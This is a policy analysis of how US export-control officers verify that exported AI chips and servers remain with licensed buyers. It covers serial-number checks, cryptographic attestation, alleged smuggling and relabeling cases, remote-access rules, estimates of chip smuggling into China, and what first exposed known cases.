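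An officer who opens a server can compare the serial numbers on its baseboard and modules with the server builder's production record. A forger needs that record as well as a convincing replica to pass this check. When prosecutors accuse the builder's own staff, as they have with Super Micro, BIS would also want the chip maker's records.

Powering a server on is a much better test of a replica. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to physically probe equipment to confirm that it works. A non-working replica fails this test however good its labels are. But a server that starts may still be missing some of its GPUs, so the officer also has to find out what is inside.

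Software can check that in about a minute, but the operator can change what appears on the screen. An officer can reduce this risk by starting the server with software that BIS brings. Many operators would object, because the machine may hold a customer's data, and a customer who rents the whole server may be the only one with the password.

### Why one running server can be worth more than 2,000 labels

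At the warehouse in the Super Micro case, a thorough test of very few servers would have been enough to reveal the fraud. If every server is a replica, plugging in any one of them reveals it. If a tenth are genuine, three servers chosen at random would all be genuine only about once in a thousand inspections. If half are genuine, five would all be genuine about 3% of the time. Reading all 2,107 labels would not expose the replicas if the labels were right.

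These tests are difficult to run on boxed servers. Someone has to unpack an eight-GPU server, lift it into place and plug it into several heavy-duty power connections, which an ordinary storage warehouse may not have. A dishonest company can therefore block the three most reliable kinds of examination by leaving its servers in boxes. Honest companies also store boxed servers while they wait for a data center to be ready, so boxes alone aren't evidence of diversion.

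BIS could address this by treating a warehouse visit as an incomplete check. The officer could rate the check unverified, have a few servers taken to a site with enough power, or return when the servers are running. A favorable rating for servers that nobody has switched on gives the company credit for passing only the easiest part of the check. A seller could apply the same rule in its own audits by withholding the next shipment until the buyer has the previous one running.

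### How attestation works

Attestation uses cryptography to identify the chip that is responding. The chip has two keys, which are very large, mathematically related numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but can't feasibly work out the private key or forge a signature.

An inspection by attestation has five steps:

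1. During manufacture, the chip receives a private key of its own, in a part of the chip that ordinary software can't read. The manufacturer also signs a certificate, a short digital document stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. At the inspection, the officer's computer sends the chip a new random number, the challenge.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature and the certificate. The signed reply can include other facts, such as which version of its built-in software the chip is running.
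4. The officer's computer checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip's signature on the challenge.
5. The officer looks up the chip's identity in the declared inventory and in the manufacturer's sales records.

If *s* is the private key, *p* the public key and *r* the random number, the chip returns

*σ = Sign(s, r)*

and the officer accepts the reply if

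*Verify(p, r, σ) = true*

The random number prevents the company from recording a valid reply and playing it back later, because an old signature doesn't match a new challenge. A 256-bit number has about 10^77 possible values, so the officer will effectively never send the same challenge twice.

A replica fails this test because it has no private key, and changing a chip's label doesn't affect the result. Altered server software can block or change the chip's reply, but it can't produce a valid signature for a chip that isn't answering, which is the test's main advantage over a list of serial numbers on a screen.

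A valid reply still doesn't prove that the chip is in the room. A server in Malaysia could forward the officer's challenge over the internet to a chip in China and return that chip's reply. The officer can guard against this by disconnecting the server from outside networks and connecting a BIS computer directly to it. Timing the reply can also help, because a relayed reply has farther to travel and takes longer to arrive.

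The method also depends on the keys staying secret. Someone who extracted the private key from one chip could build a device that authenticates as that chip. Theft of the manufacturer's signing key would be far more serious, because a forger could then create certificates for any number of nonexistent chips. The manufacturer can withdraw a certificate once it learns of a theft, but this only helps if officers check an up-to-date list of withdrawn certificates.

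BIS would need records as well as cryptography to match the chips that respond with the chips sold under a license. The manufacturer would have to tell BIS which electronic identity belongs to which serial number and sale. A chip registry could hold this information.

Avellar and Grunewald write that advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers. They propose reading serial numbers first and then confirming by attestation, which makes sense for servers in boxes. In a running data center, the reverse order may be better, because software can send challenges to many chips without anyone opening a server. A site with 2,107 servers has 16,856 GPUs. Checking all of them one at a time, at one second each, would take less than five hours, so the officer wouldn't need a sample.

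Spares and broken GPUs might not answer even at an honest site, so the officer should list these separately and examine them by hand.

### Concealment inside the server

Replicas and moved labels are ways to fake a whole server. People can also hide or swap individual chips, but court papers document only some of these methods:

| Method | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Replica servers with matching labels | Alleged in the Super Micro indictment, with photographs |
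| Labels moved to replicas and their boxes | Alleged in the same indictment, with camera stills |
| GPUs relabeled under an invented brand | Alleged in two criminal complaints, and seen by agents |
| An identifier moved from one chip to another | Anticipated by Avellar and Grunewald |
| GPUs removed from a server that stays in place | Anticipated, but not alleged in these cases |
| False attestation replies | Anticipated, but not alleged in these cases |

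A smuggler has good reasons to take the GPUs and leave the server case in place. The GPU modules account for most of a server's value, take up much less space than the whole server, and can be sold separately. The Janford indictment includes 50 separate H200 GPUs, and the networks in the Houston case traded in baseboards. There is no known case of someone emptying servers that were due for inspection, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an officer who never opens a server or reads its GPUs in software can't tell that it has been emptied.

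A server without its GPUs is lighter, uses much less electricity and gives off less heat, all of which an officer can notice. An electricity bill can therefore help to check a whole site, but it can't show which servers are missing GPUs. A low bill could also mean that the operator has too few customers.

Swapped identifiers are harder to see. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could move the identifier from one chip to another so that the substitute appears compliant, or use replica chips with the right identifiers. Both warnings are about chips that owners would send to an American office for checking, but the same tricks could work inside a server. If the substitute looks like the original, opening the case won't expose it. The electronic identity stays with the original chip, so software will normally show a mismatch with the label, and attestation will show it even if the operator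 has altered the software.

A legitimate repair can also cause such a mismatch, so the officer should first request the repair record and ask the manufacturer what happened to the old module.

### The "SANDKYAN" labels

In the Houston case, the false labels had the opposite purpose. They made controlled GPUs look like ordinary goods so the GPUs could leave the United States without attracting attention.

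This account comes from sworn statements by two BIS agents, both titled *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025; O'Neill, 2025). Fox's complaint charged Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company with a parent in Beijing, with conspiring to violate export controls. O'Neill's charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a technology company in Brooklyn, with conspiring to smuggle goods. The claims in both complaints are allegations, although agents saw part of the scheme themselves.

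According to the agents, a logistics company in Hong Kong and a related technology company in Shenzhen had been obtaining Nvidia GPUs through American intermediaries since at least November 2023. One intermediary, a Houston company, bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Its orders indicated that the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand.

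The GPUs went to warehouses in the New York area, where so-called engineers came to "test and inspect" them. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired these people to replace Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", which investigators believe is a fake company. One engineer told agents that he had done this four or five times. The new labels were always already there, and the warehouse addresses came through a group chat with 20 to 30 members.

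Export filings matched the disguise, describing the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". Orders to the warehouse company typically gave the number, weight and size of the pallets, but not their contents. An analyst who searched the filings for GPUs would have missed these shipments, and BIS would have had no reason to send an officer abroad for an end-use check on them.

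To find such goods, someone has to open a box before export and recognize its contents. In this case, a representative of the warehouse company had watched the engineers work, seen that the products were marked "Nvidia", and taken photographs. On 10 May 2025, the representative told agents that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were on the way. Two days later, agents, including one working undercover, saw people relabeling GPUs there. BIS detained the goods.

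Using false labels also carries a risk. When an employee of Yuan's company received instructions to relabel a different batch, Yuan allegedly objected that fake labels could cause problems. The employee removed the Nvidia labels without replacing them. An inspector who opened one of those boxes would have found a data center GPU with no maker's label, which is itself a good reason to stop a shipment.

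The intended recipients of the detained GPUs thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million for their release, Fox writes, but insisted on an inspection before paying. About two weeks later, six people came to examine the goods, at least four of them from Yuan's company.

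## What a correct count leaves unverified

Suppose the officer finds all 100 servers at the Malaysian data center, attestation confirms the identity of each of the 800 GPUs, and the identities match the sales records. BIS then knows that the right chips were in the right building on the day of the visit. It still doesn't know where they will be next week, whether the company has more chips at another address, who really owns the company, or whose programs the chips are running.

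### Between one visit and the next

If the officer returns a year later and finds the same 800 GPUs, BIS knows only where they were on two days. If some are missing, BIS finds out only then. A company that sells servers at a random point in the year has six months, on average, before the next visit, or almost twelve if it sells them just after the officer leaves. A large training run usually takes a few months, so the buyer in China could finish one before BIS noticed the GPUs were gone.

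The first visit can also come late, for example when a specialist picks an export from five years ago. An officer who finds that server in its rack can't tell where it was for the first four years.

Advance notice helps a dishonest company less if the officer checks the chips' identities instead of only counting them. To pass a count, the company can borrow servers from a nearby data center in a day or two. If the officer uses attestation to identify the chips, the company has to bring back the original ones. For chips in China, that means persuading the buyer to part with them and getting them through customs, which could easily take more than two weeks. But even short notice lets the company hide evidence of how it uses the chips, because an operator can cut off a remote customer in minutes.

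Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspections could be scheduled or unannounced, depending on the risk and the company's record. For unannounced visits, the buyer would have to agree in advance, perhaps as a license condition, to admit an officer on any working day. If the buyer rents its space, the building's owner would also have to agree. The host government would have to give standing consent instead of approving each visit. BIS would also need an officer close by, since a trip that involves an embassy and a foreign ministry is hard to keep secret.

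A sudden request for documents could also warn a company that inspectors are coming. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first uploads its license, inventory, rack map and shipping logs. BIS could avoid this warning by requiring buyers to keep these documents on file and up to date.

Even an unannounced visit misses goods in transit or storage, and a company can explain a gap by saying that the missing servers are on their way. The officer can compare this claim with the carrier's tracking data, the warehouse's receiving records, and the air waybill (for air freight) or bill of lading (for sea freight). The officer can also check whether the number said to be in transit is plausible. If a company receives 40 servers a month and each takes half a month to get from the factory to a rack, about 20 should be on their way at any time. If the company says 60 are on their way, it is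 implying that each takes about six weeks to arrive, which the carrier can confirm or deny.

Chips can't respond to a challenge until someone installs and powers them, so until then BIS has to rely on documents or open the boxes. Smugglers can take advantage of this period. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a logistics company repacked the servers for China after their delivery in Southeast Asia.

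### Undeclared sites and the Iraq precedent

Officers visit the addresses BIS knows about. A company with 800 GPUs at its declared data center and another 400 in a building across town can pass every inspection of the first site.

Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because its early inspections concentrated on declared facilities. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. The IAEA's inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although every weapons program involved was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon.

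After Iraq, governments greatly strengthened the system. To find secret facilities, the IAEA combines its own analysis with tips from national intelligence agencies, then investigates suspect sites. Many states have also accepted Additional Protocols, agreements that make it politically easier to inspect a suspect site and that extend declarations and inspections to some non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear ones. The IAEA now takes a "state-level" approach, planning its inspections from a broad range of information about a state's nuclear capabilities.

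Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and a successful secret program would not be among the known failures.

For chips, BIS could similarly judge a company as a whole by asking whether its purchases, sites, electricity supply, finances and customers fit together. But the comparison with nuclear inspections breaks down in several places:

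- The IAEA can ask the government that signed the agreement to open a suspect building. With chips, the declared site may be in Malaysia and the secret one in China, which has no treaty obligation to let BIS in.
- States must declare all the nuclear material in their territory, but no country declares all its AI chips. Baker also thought governments were probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI, which they treated as a lower priority than nuclear weapons.
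- In Iraq the government itself ran the secret program. Chip smugglers are often private companies, and their host government may know nothing about them. A judgment about Malaysia as a whole would tell BIS little about one company there.
- Nuclear work can leave radioactive traces, but a small data center looks like any other industrial building. A thousand GPUs fill 125 servers and need about 1.25 megawatts plus cooling.

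A country with uranium deposits can produce nuclear material that nobody else has counted. BIS has an advantage here because every controlled chip starts in the production records of a few companies. BIS could learn the worldwide total from those records, even though later records have gaps.

### Renting chips without moving them

A company that can't buy the chips may be able to rent them while they stay in an approved data center. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. It cites reporting that users linked to China used intermediaries in countries with permissive rules to hide their identities.

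For years, American export rules mostly allowed such rentals. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. But in May 2025 guidance, it warned that exporters might need a license if they knew both that a data center would train AI models for companies headquartered in China and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters will rarely know that much about a data center's customers.

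Under the November 2026 rule, it is enough for exporters to know that rentals to such companies will exceed the threshold of about 95 H200 servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as aligning remote-access protections with the controls on physical shipments.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose the Malaysian company buys its servers for local customers and, two years later, rents all 100 to a Chinese AI developer. That change requires a license. Morrison Foerster says this applies even if whoever has the chips by then took no part in the original sale. The legal status of deployments from before the rule is less clear. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about it "contestable", so an officer who finds a Chinese customer with a contract from 2025 can't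 assume that the original deal was illegal.

To enforce the threshold, BIS needs evidence that hardware inspections can't provide. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing billing records, usage data and the logs that show which machines a cloud company assigned to each customer. Billing totals alone can't show whether a customer exceeded the threshold. If a Chinese customer rents 90 servers for a 30-day month, which is within the threshold, the bill comes to 518,400 GPU-hours (90 × 8 × 24 × 30). Renting all 100 servers for 27 days exceeds the threshold but gives the same total. Only the assignment logs, which the operator keeps, can distinguish the two cases.

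A customer can also split its rentals among operators. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole. But a Chinese company could rent 90 servers from each of three unconnected operators. It would have 2,160 GPUs, nearly three times the threshold, while each operator stayed below it. Training one model across three sites is difficult, but the company could easily use them for separate experiments or to serve its users.

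Tang and Tran report that some members of their working group thought the threshold might have to be ten times lower if a customer could split a job across ten clusters. For the November rule, that would mean about 76 H200 chips, or fewer than ten servers. Cloud companies would then have to monitor many more ordinary customers, and might have to compare payment and identity details across accounts to find the few who were working together.

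Better control of rentals could make counting more important. Tang and Tran expect that some companies may buy hardware, including smuggled hardware, if cloud access becomes harder to get.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule restricts the export and transfer of chips. It doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center, because those chips never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over such rentals by extending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cloud computing services. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it was still before Congress in July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

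Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill could help companies that want to report a suspicious customer, but companies that profit from hiding such customers would have no reason to report them.

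### Who owns the operator

A restricted company can also own the data center operator through intermediaries. The chips then stay in the approved building under the approved company's name, so the officer finds nothing wrong.

Because the license rules depend on a company's ultimate parent, the November rule requires data centers and exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by people in the restricted countries, as Johnson quotes it. For high-risk buyers, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters collect the names of parent companies, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own a company), and the size of each shareholding. Commercial software can compare the names with government lists and company registers, but it can miss an owner who isn't in its data.

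The Bureau of Industry and Security has also tried to stop companies on the Entity List from working through subsidiaries. Its September 2025 rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by one or more listed entities. Two listed companies with 25% each would meet that threshold, but one with 49% would not, even if a friendly unlisted shareholder held the rest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule that November until 9 November 2026, unless it extended the suspension. With or without the rule, someone has to find out who the shareholders are, and they may own their shares through a shell company in another country.

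### What each finding can answer

The table compares an officer's possible findings with the four questions from the opening section. Each row applies when the officer has made only that finding.

| Finding | Are the items here? | What are they? | Who controls them? | What are they used for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right number | The right number of boxes is here today | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
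| Right serial numbers | Yes, if the labels are genuine | The exported servers, if the labels are genuine | Unknown | Unknown |
| Working equipment | Working machines are here today | Real servers, but perhaps not the exported ones | Unknown | Unknown |
| Proven identity | Yes, if the officer has ruled out a relayed reply | The exported chips, if they match the sales records | Unknown | Unknown |

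Examining the hardware more carefully improves the answers in the first two columns but not in the last two. For those, BIS needs the company's ownership and customer records. An officer can ask for these during the same visit, but a good count does not replace them.

### When an exact count isn't needed

An officer can sometimes find strong evidence of a violation without any of these examinations, as in Avellar and Grunewald's example of the building too small for its chips.

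Suppose a company has bought 512 eight-GPU servers for one data center, and the building's electrical connection can deliver 2 megawatts. At 10 kilowatts per server, that is enough to run 200 servers, even if no power goes to cooling. The officer can therefore establish, without reading any labels, that at least 312 servers can't be running there at full load. Cooling capacity sets a similar limit, because nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat that the building has to remove.

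Floor space is weaker evidence because operators can pack racks more tightly. A room with 60 racks holds 240 servers at four per rack, but 480 at eight. The officer would have to know how much power and cooling each rack gets before concluding that the room was far too small for 512 servers.

This kind of evidence is also hard to fake at short notice, because a company with two weeks' warning can borrow servers or set up replicas but can't build a substation in that time.

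A site may lack enough power for innocent reasons. A buyer may have received its servers before the electricity company finished the connection, or may be filling a new building in stages. Suppose that 5 of 100 sites are diverting chips, that 4 of those 5 lack enough power, and that 5 of the 95 honest sites lack it too. Then 4 of the 9 sites without enough power are diverting chips. The shortage raises the probability of diversion from 5% to 44%, which is more than enough to justify an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The officer should then ask to see the servers that aren't running. An honest buyer can show them in storage, along with a contract and a date for the new connection.

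The test also works in only one direction. Enough power doesn't prove that all the servers are there, so the test misses most partial diversion. It also can't show who rents the servers that are running.

The main advantage of checking a data center's infrastructure is that a seller can do it before the chips leave the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 guidance recommends asking the data center to confirm in writing that it has the infrastructure to run the servers, then verifying this through a site visit or an independent auditor. A seller who suspects a staged visit, like the one alleged in the Taiwan case, can ask the electricity company how much power the site's connection can deliver.

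## How diversion has been estimated and exposed

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. Researchers have estimated the number from press reports, court papers and trade records. None of the main estimates uses results from BIS inspections.

### Three attempts to measure smuggling

In the CNAS paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range of about 20,000 to 800,000. They broke two smuggling routes into factors, such as the number of sellers in China and the chips each sells in a year. They used press reports to set a range for each factor, then combined the ranges.

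The weakest assumption is the number of chips per seller. Epoch AI, which reused these inputs, lists them as 38 to 150 sellers with 204 to 12,000 chips each. Multiplying the geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, gives roughly 120,000 chips. But the top of the chips-per-seller range is almost 60 times the bottom, and much of the evidence is what smugglers told journalists. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may offer the same stock.

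Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Only some sellers gave quantities, and some listings were probably fake, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents measure computing power, and a newer B200 counts as about 2.5 of them. The median estimate in actual chips is about 466,000.

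That figure is the average of two models' estimates. The first model starts with publicly alleged diversions, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The resulting median is 530,000. The second model multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, as Grunewald and Fist did, and adds chips that bypass the sellers. Its median is 700,000.

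The first model's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to have been exposed. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 520,000 at an exposure rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. There is no good evidence from chip smuggling itself for choosing among these rates.

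Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. If Nvidia is right that it found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips, most of Megaspeed's 111,000 H100-equivalents should be removed from that total. The two cases may also be connected. Shuwei Shao, whom prosecutors added to the Super Micro case as a defendant in December, allegedly used companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If one network was behind both cases, they are weaker evidence of how often smuggling is discovered than two unrelated cases would be.

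C4ADS counted only what it could find in records. Besides the 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, it found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It gives no central estimate or range for all smuggling, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. At $50,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would have held about 270 chips. Adding the 56 chips bought by universities and institutes gives a total of less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

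C4ADS's method works only when someone has described the goods truthfully. It would not find the Houston network's GPUs, which were described as "adapters" when they left the United States. A university's purchase record doesn't show when a chip entered China, and some older chips could have arrived before the controls.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, about 169,000 chips, is close to Grunewald and Fist's, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of their model. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk, also starts from Grunewald and Fist's number.

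### Why inspection results can't supply the number

Inspections could in principle measure diversion better than these methods because an officer can examine the servers rather than rely on smugglers' claims. But the result depends on how BIS chooses the sites.

Suppose specialists are *k* times as likely to pick a site that is diverting chips as an honest one. If officers find diversion at a share *s* of the sites they visit, the true share is:

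*p = s / (s + k(1 − s))*

Suppose officers find diversion at 6 of 100 sites. If the sites were chosen at random, *k* is 1 and the best estimate of the true share is 6%. If specialists are good at spotting suspicious buyers and *k* is 10, the true share is only about 0.6%. If they tend to overlook smugglers and *k* is 0.5, it is about 11%. BIS doesn't know *k*, so it can't tell which estimate is right.

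Random selection would solve that problem, but a hundred visits would still give only a rough estimate. If officers found 6 diversions in 100 random visits, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 2% to 13%, even if they recognized every diversion.

Converting a share of sites into a number of chips is harder still, because a few companies may account for most of the smuggling. If two of 2,000 buyers were responsible for nearly all of it, 100 random visits would miss both about 90% of the time. The estimate would then be far too low, but it would be far too high if an officer visited one of the two. BIS could reduce this problem by giving large buyers a higher, known chance of selection and adjusting the estimate to account for that. The estimate would still miss front companies that have no site to visit.

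### What first exposed the known cases

The table covers six US prosecutions from 2025 and 2026, a case in Taiwan and a seizure in Malaysia. The last column gives the earliest public sign that someone had noticed a problem. "Unknown" means the published accounts discussed here don't include one, although court files may.

| Case | Alleged scale | First known trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang, California, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Unknown |
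| Janford, Florida, November 2025 | 400 GPUs exported, two more shipments stopped | Unknown |
| Houston network, December 2025 | At least $160 million | Informant at a warehouse company, May 2025 |
| Super Micro, New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion | Company audit, from late 2024 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Georgia, March 2026 | $170 million order, not completed | Seller's compliance review, January 2024 |
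| Flying Tiger, Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Unknown |
| Lui, California, October 2026 | More than $300 million | Unknown |
| Airport seizure, Malaysia, October 2026 | 30 servers worth $12.2 million | Customs search, 15 October 2026 |

Where the table lists a trigger, that trigger may not have started the official investigation. In the Houston case, investigators may have suspected the network before they heard from the informant. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) gives the network's scale. Agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

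There is little public explanation of how two of the cases began. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly exported chips from October 2022 to July 2025 (giga.law's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips*). In the Janford case, the indictment describes one defendant's company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs (Fortune, 2025). An approved seller therefore won't necessarily report a suspicious buyer.

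**The Georgia order.** This case has the clearest public account of how a company spotted a problem. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips, in the name of a Thai company. English allegedly certified that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million toward the order.

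Before a compliance review in January 2024, English asked the seller to add two partners to an email thread. The seller noticed that one partner's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. An attempt to order another 500 servers through a second Thai company also failed.

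These checks were much cheaper than sending an officer to Thailand, and they worked before anything shipped. But they worked partly because English was careless. Prosecutors filed charges two years later, and the announcement doesn't explain how the case reached them.

On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of GPU servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) adds that the alleged shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024.

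EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A bank might have noticed these payments, because shipping companies normally charge to move goods rather than buy them. The figure probably comes from financial records, but investigators may have obtained them only after they suspected Lui.

In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Malaysia. An official there later heard from a co-conspirator that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. That conversation may have started the investigation, or the official may have been asking on behalf of American investigators. An export control officer who asked to see the servers in Malaysia after they had left would also have had a good chance of exposing the scheme, but there is no public record of such a visit.

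Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with AI chips during an inspection in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The paperwork described them as electric components. They were in transit between two Asian countries without the required permit, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs has not named either country, so it isn't known whether the servers were going to China.

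Customs officials link the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. In June they had seized 72 servers in the same free trade zone. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) values those servers at 16.7 million Singapore dollars, which is about 13 million US dollars, or $180,000 per server. The figure in October was about $407,000 per server. The June servers may have been cheaper models, or someone may have undervalued them.

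After the June seizure, customs officers may have been looking for similar shipments, so the October search was not necessarily random. An officer inspecting Malaysian data centers would have found neither shipment, because the servers were only passing through the airport.

In the Taiwanese case, Super Micro attributes the arrests of two former employees to its cooperation with the authorities, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). It is unclear whether the company first reported them or answered investigators' questions. Customs may also have exposed the scheme by stopping the last 56 servers.

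### What eight cases can show

The first known trigger was a company's own review in two of the eight cases, an informant in one and a customs search in another. No public account identifies an officer's visit, a press report or financial records as the first trigger. In the Super Micro case, the Commerce Department's visit came about a year after the company's audit began.

But the other four triggers are unknown. If all four were visits by officers, such visits would be the most common trigger in the table. Investigators have good reasons to keep their sources secret, particularly informants, so the public record may never be complete.

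Prosecuted cases are also a selected sample. American prosecutors need evidence and usually a defendant they can arrest. All six US cases involve people or companies in the United States, so it isn't surprising that an American seller or warehouse company noticed something. A reseller in Singapore who secretly supplies a buyer in China is much less likely to appear in an American court. The table supports using company reviews, informants and customs searches alongside visits, but because of this selection it can't show which method finds the most smuggling.

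A list of cases also leaves out diversion that inspections prevented. Suppose 20 buyers would divert their chips without inspections, but the risk of a visit deters 10 of them. Officers then catch one of the other 10. The list would contain one case, although inspections also prevented 10.

The Taiwanese case gives a rough idea of the risk needed to deter a smuggler. Prosecutors estimate that the group made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers*. That is about $286,000 per server. If a smuggler gains *G* from each successful sale and loses *L* when officials seize a server, the risk of seizure at which smuggling stops paying is:

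*p = G / (G + L)*

With a loss of $400,000 per server, *p* is about 42%. BIS's current visits fall far short of that for most buyers. The threat of prison makes smuggling riskier for people whom prosecutors can reach. Taiwanese prosecutors, for example, sought the five-year maximum sentence for four defendants. But a buyer in China who works through a shell company risks little more than losing the servers.

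Some smugglers appear to take inspections seriously. Grunewald and Fist describe a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold about 2,400 H100s in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later, the chips went to China. The threat of inspection added cost and delay but didn't stop the diversion. Buyers who were deterred altogether would not appear in reports like this one. BIS could learn more about deterrence by increasing visits in some randomly chosen areas and checking whether suspicious orders fell there.

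### Whether smuggling has defeated the controls

Grunewald and Fist conclude that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" the controls. Sellers in China told journalists that controlled chips were easy to get. In 2024, smuggled chips reportedly cost little more than legal chips did in the United States and arrived within weeks. Of 22 notable AI models developed only in China by 2025, just two were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total computing power, and its upper bound implies more than half.

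After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released two strong models around the start of 2025, some commentators went further and argued that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist reject this because DeepSeek trained both models on H800s, a version of the H100 that Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. The figure of two models in 22 has the same weakness, because developers could have bought many of their American chips legally.

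The small estimated scale of smuggling is some evidence that the controls still work. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips amounted to only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is that smuggled chips provided 10% of the computing power China acquired for training models and 6% of what it acquired for running them.

Prices also suggest that smugglers haven't met the demand. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if supply were plentiful. In six months, BIS approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to China, about twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Those chips may not all have been bought, but the approvals suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more chips than smugglers had supplied.

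If the central estimates are right, the controls have limited China's computing power despite large-scale smuggling. This conclusion would be much weaker if only a tenth of the smuggling has been discovered. The controls have done less to keep small numbers of chips from particular users. Most of the institutions that bought the 56 chips C4ADS identified have ties to China's government and defense industry. A military laboratory can probably get a few dozen chips, but a company that wants several hundred thousand will find it much harder.

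## Auditors, cameras, recalled chips and location signals

BIS has few officers, and each visit covers one site on one day. Several proposals would let BIS learn where chips are without sending its own officers. Private auditors could make the visits, a data center's staff could show the servers on video, owners could send in chips that BIS picks at random, or the chips could answer timed messages over the internet.

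| Supplement | What BIS receives | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | A report on a site visit | What an officer could have found that day |
| Fixed cameras | Continuous footage of the racks | Whether anyone has moved equipment since the last inspection |
| Video walkthrough | Live footage that an auditor directs | What is in the racks the auditor asks to see |
| Return request | One GPU, by courier | That this GPU was within a day or two's journey |
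| Delay-based location verification | A signed reply and the time it took | That this GPU is within a certain distance of a known server |

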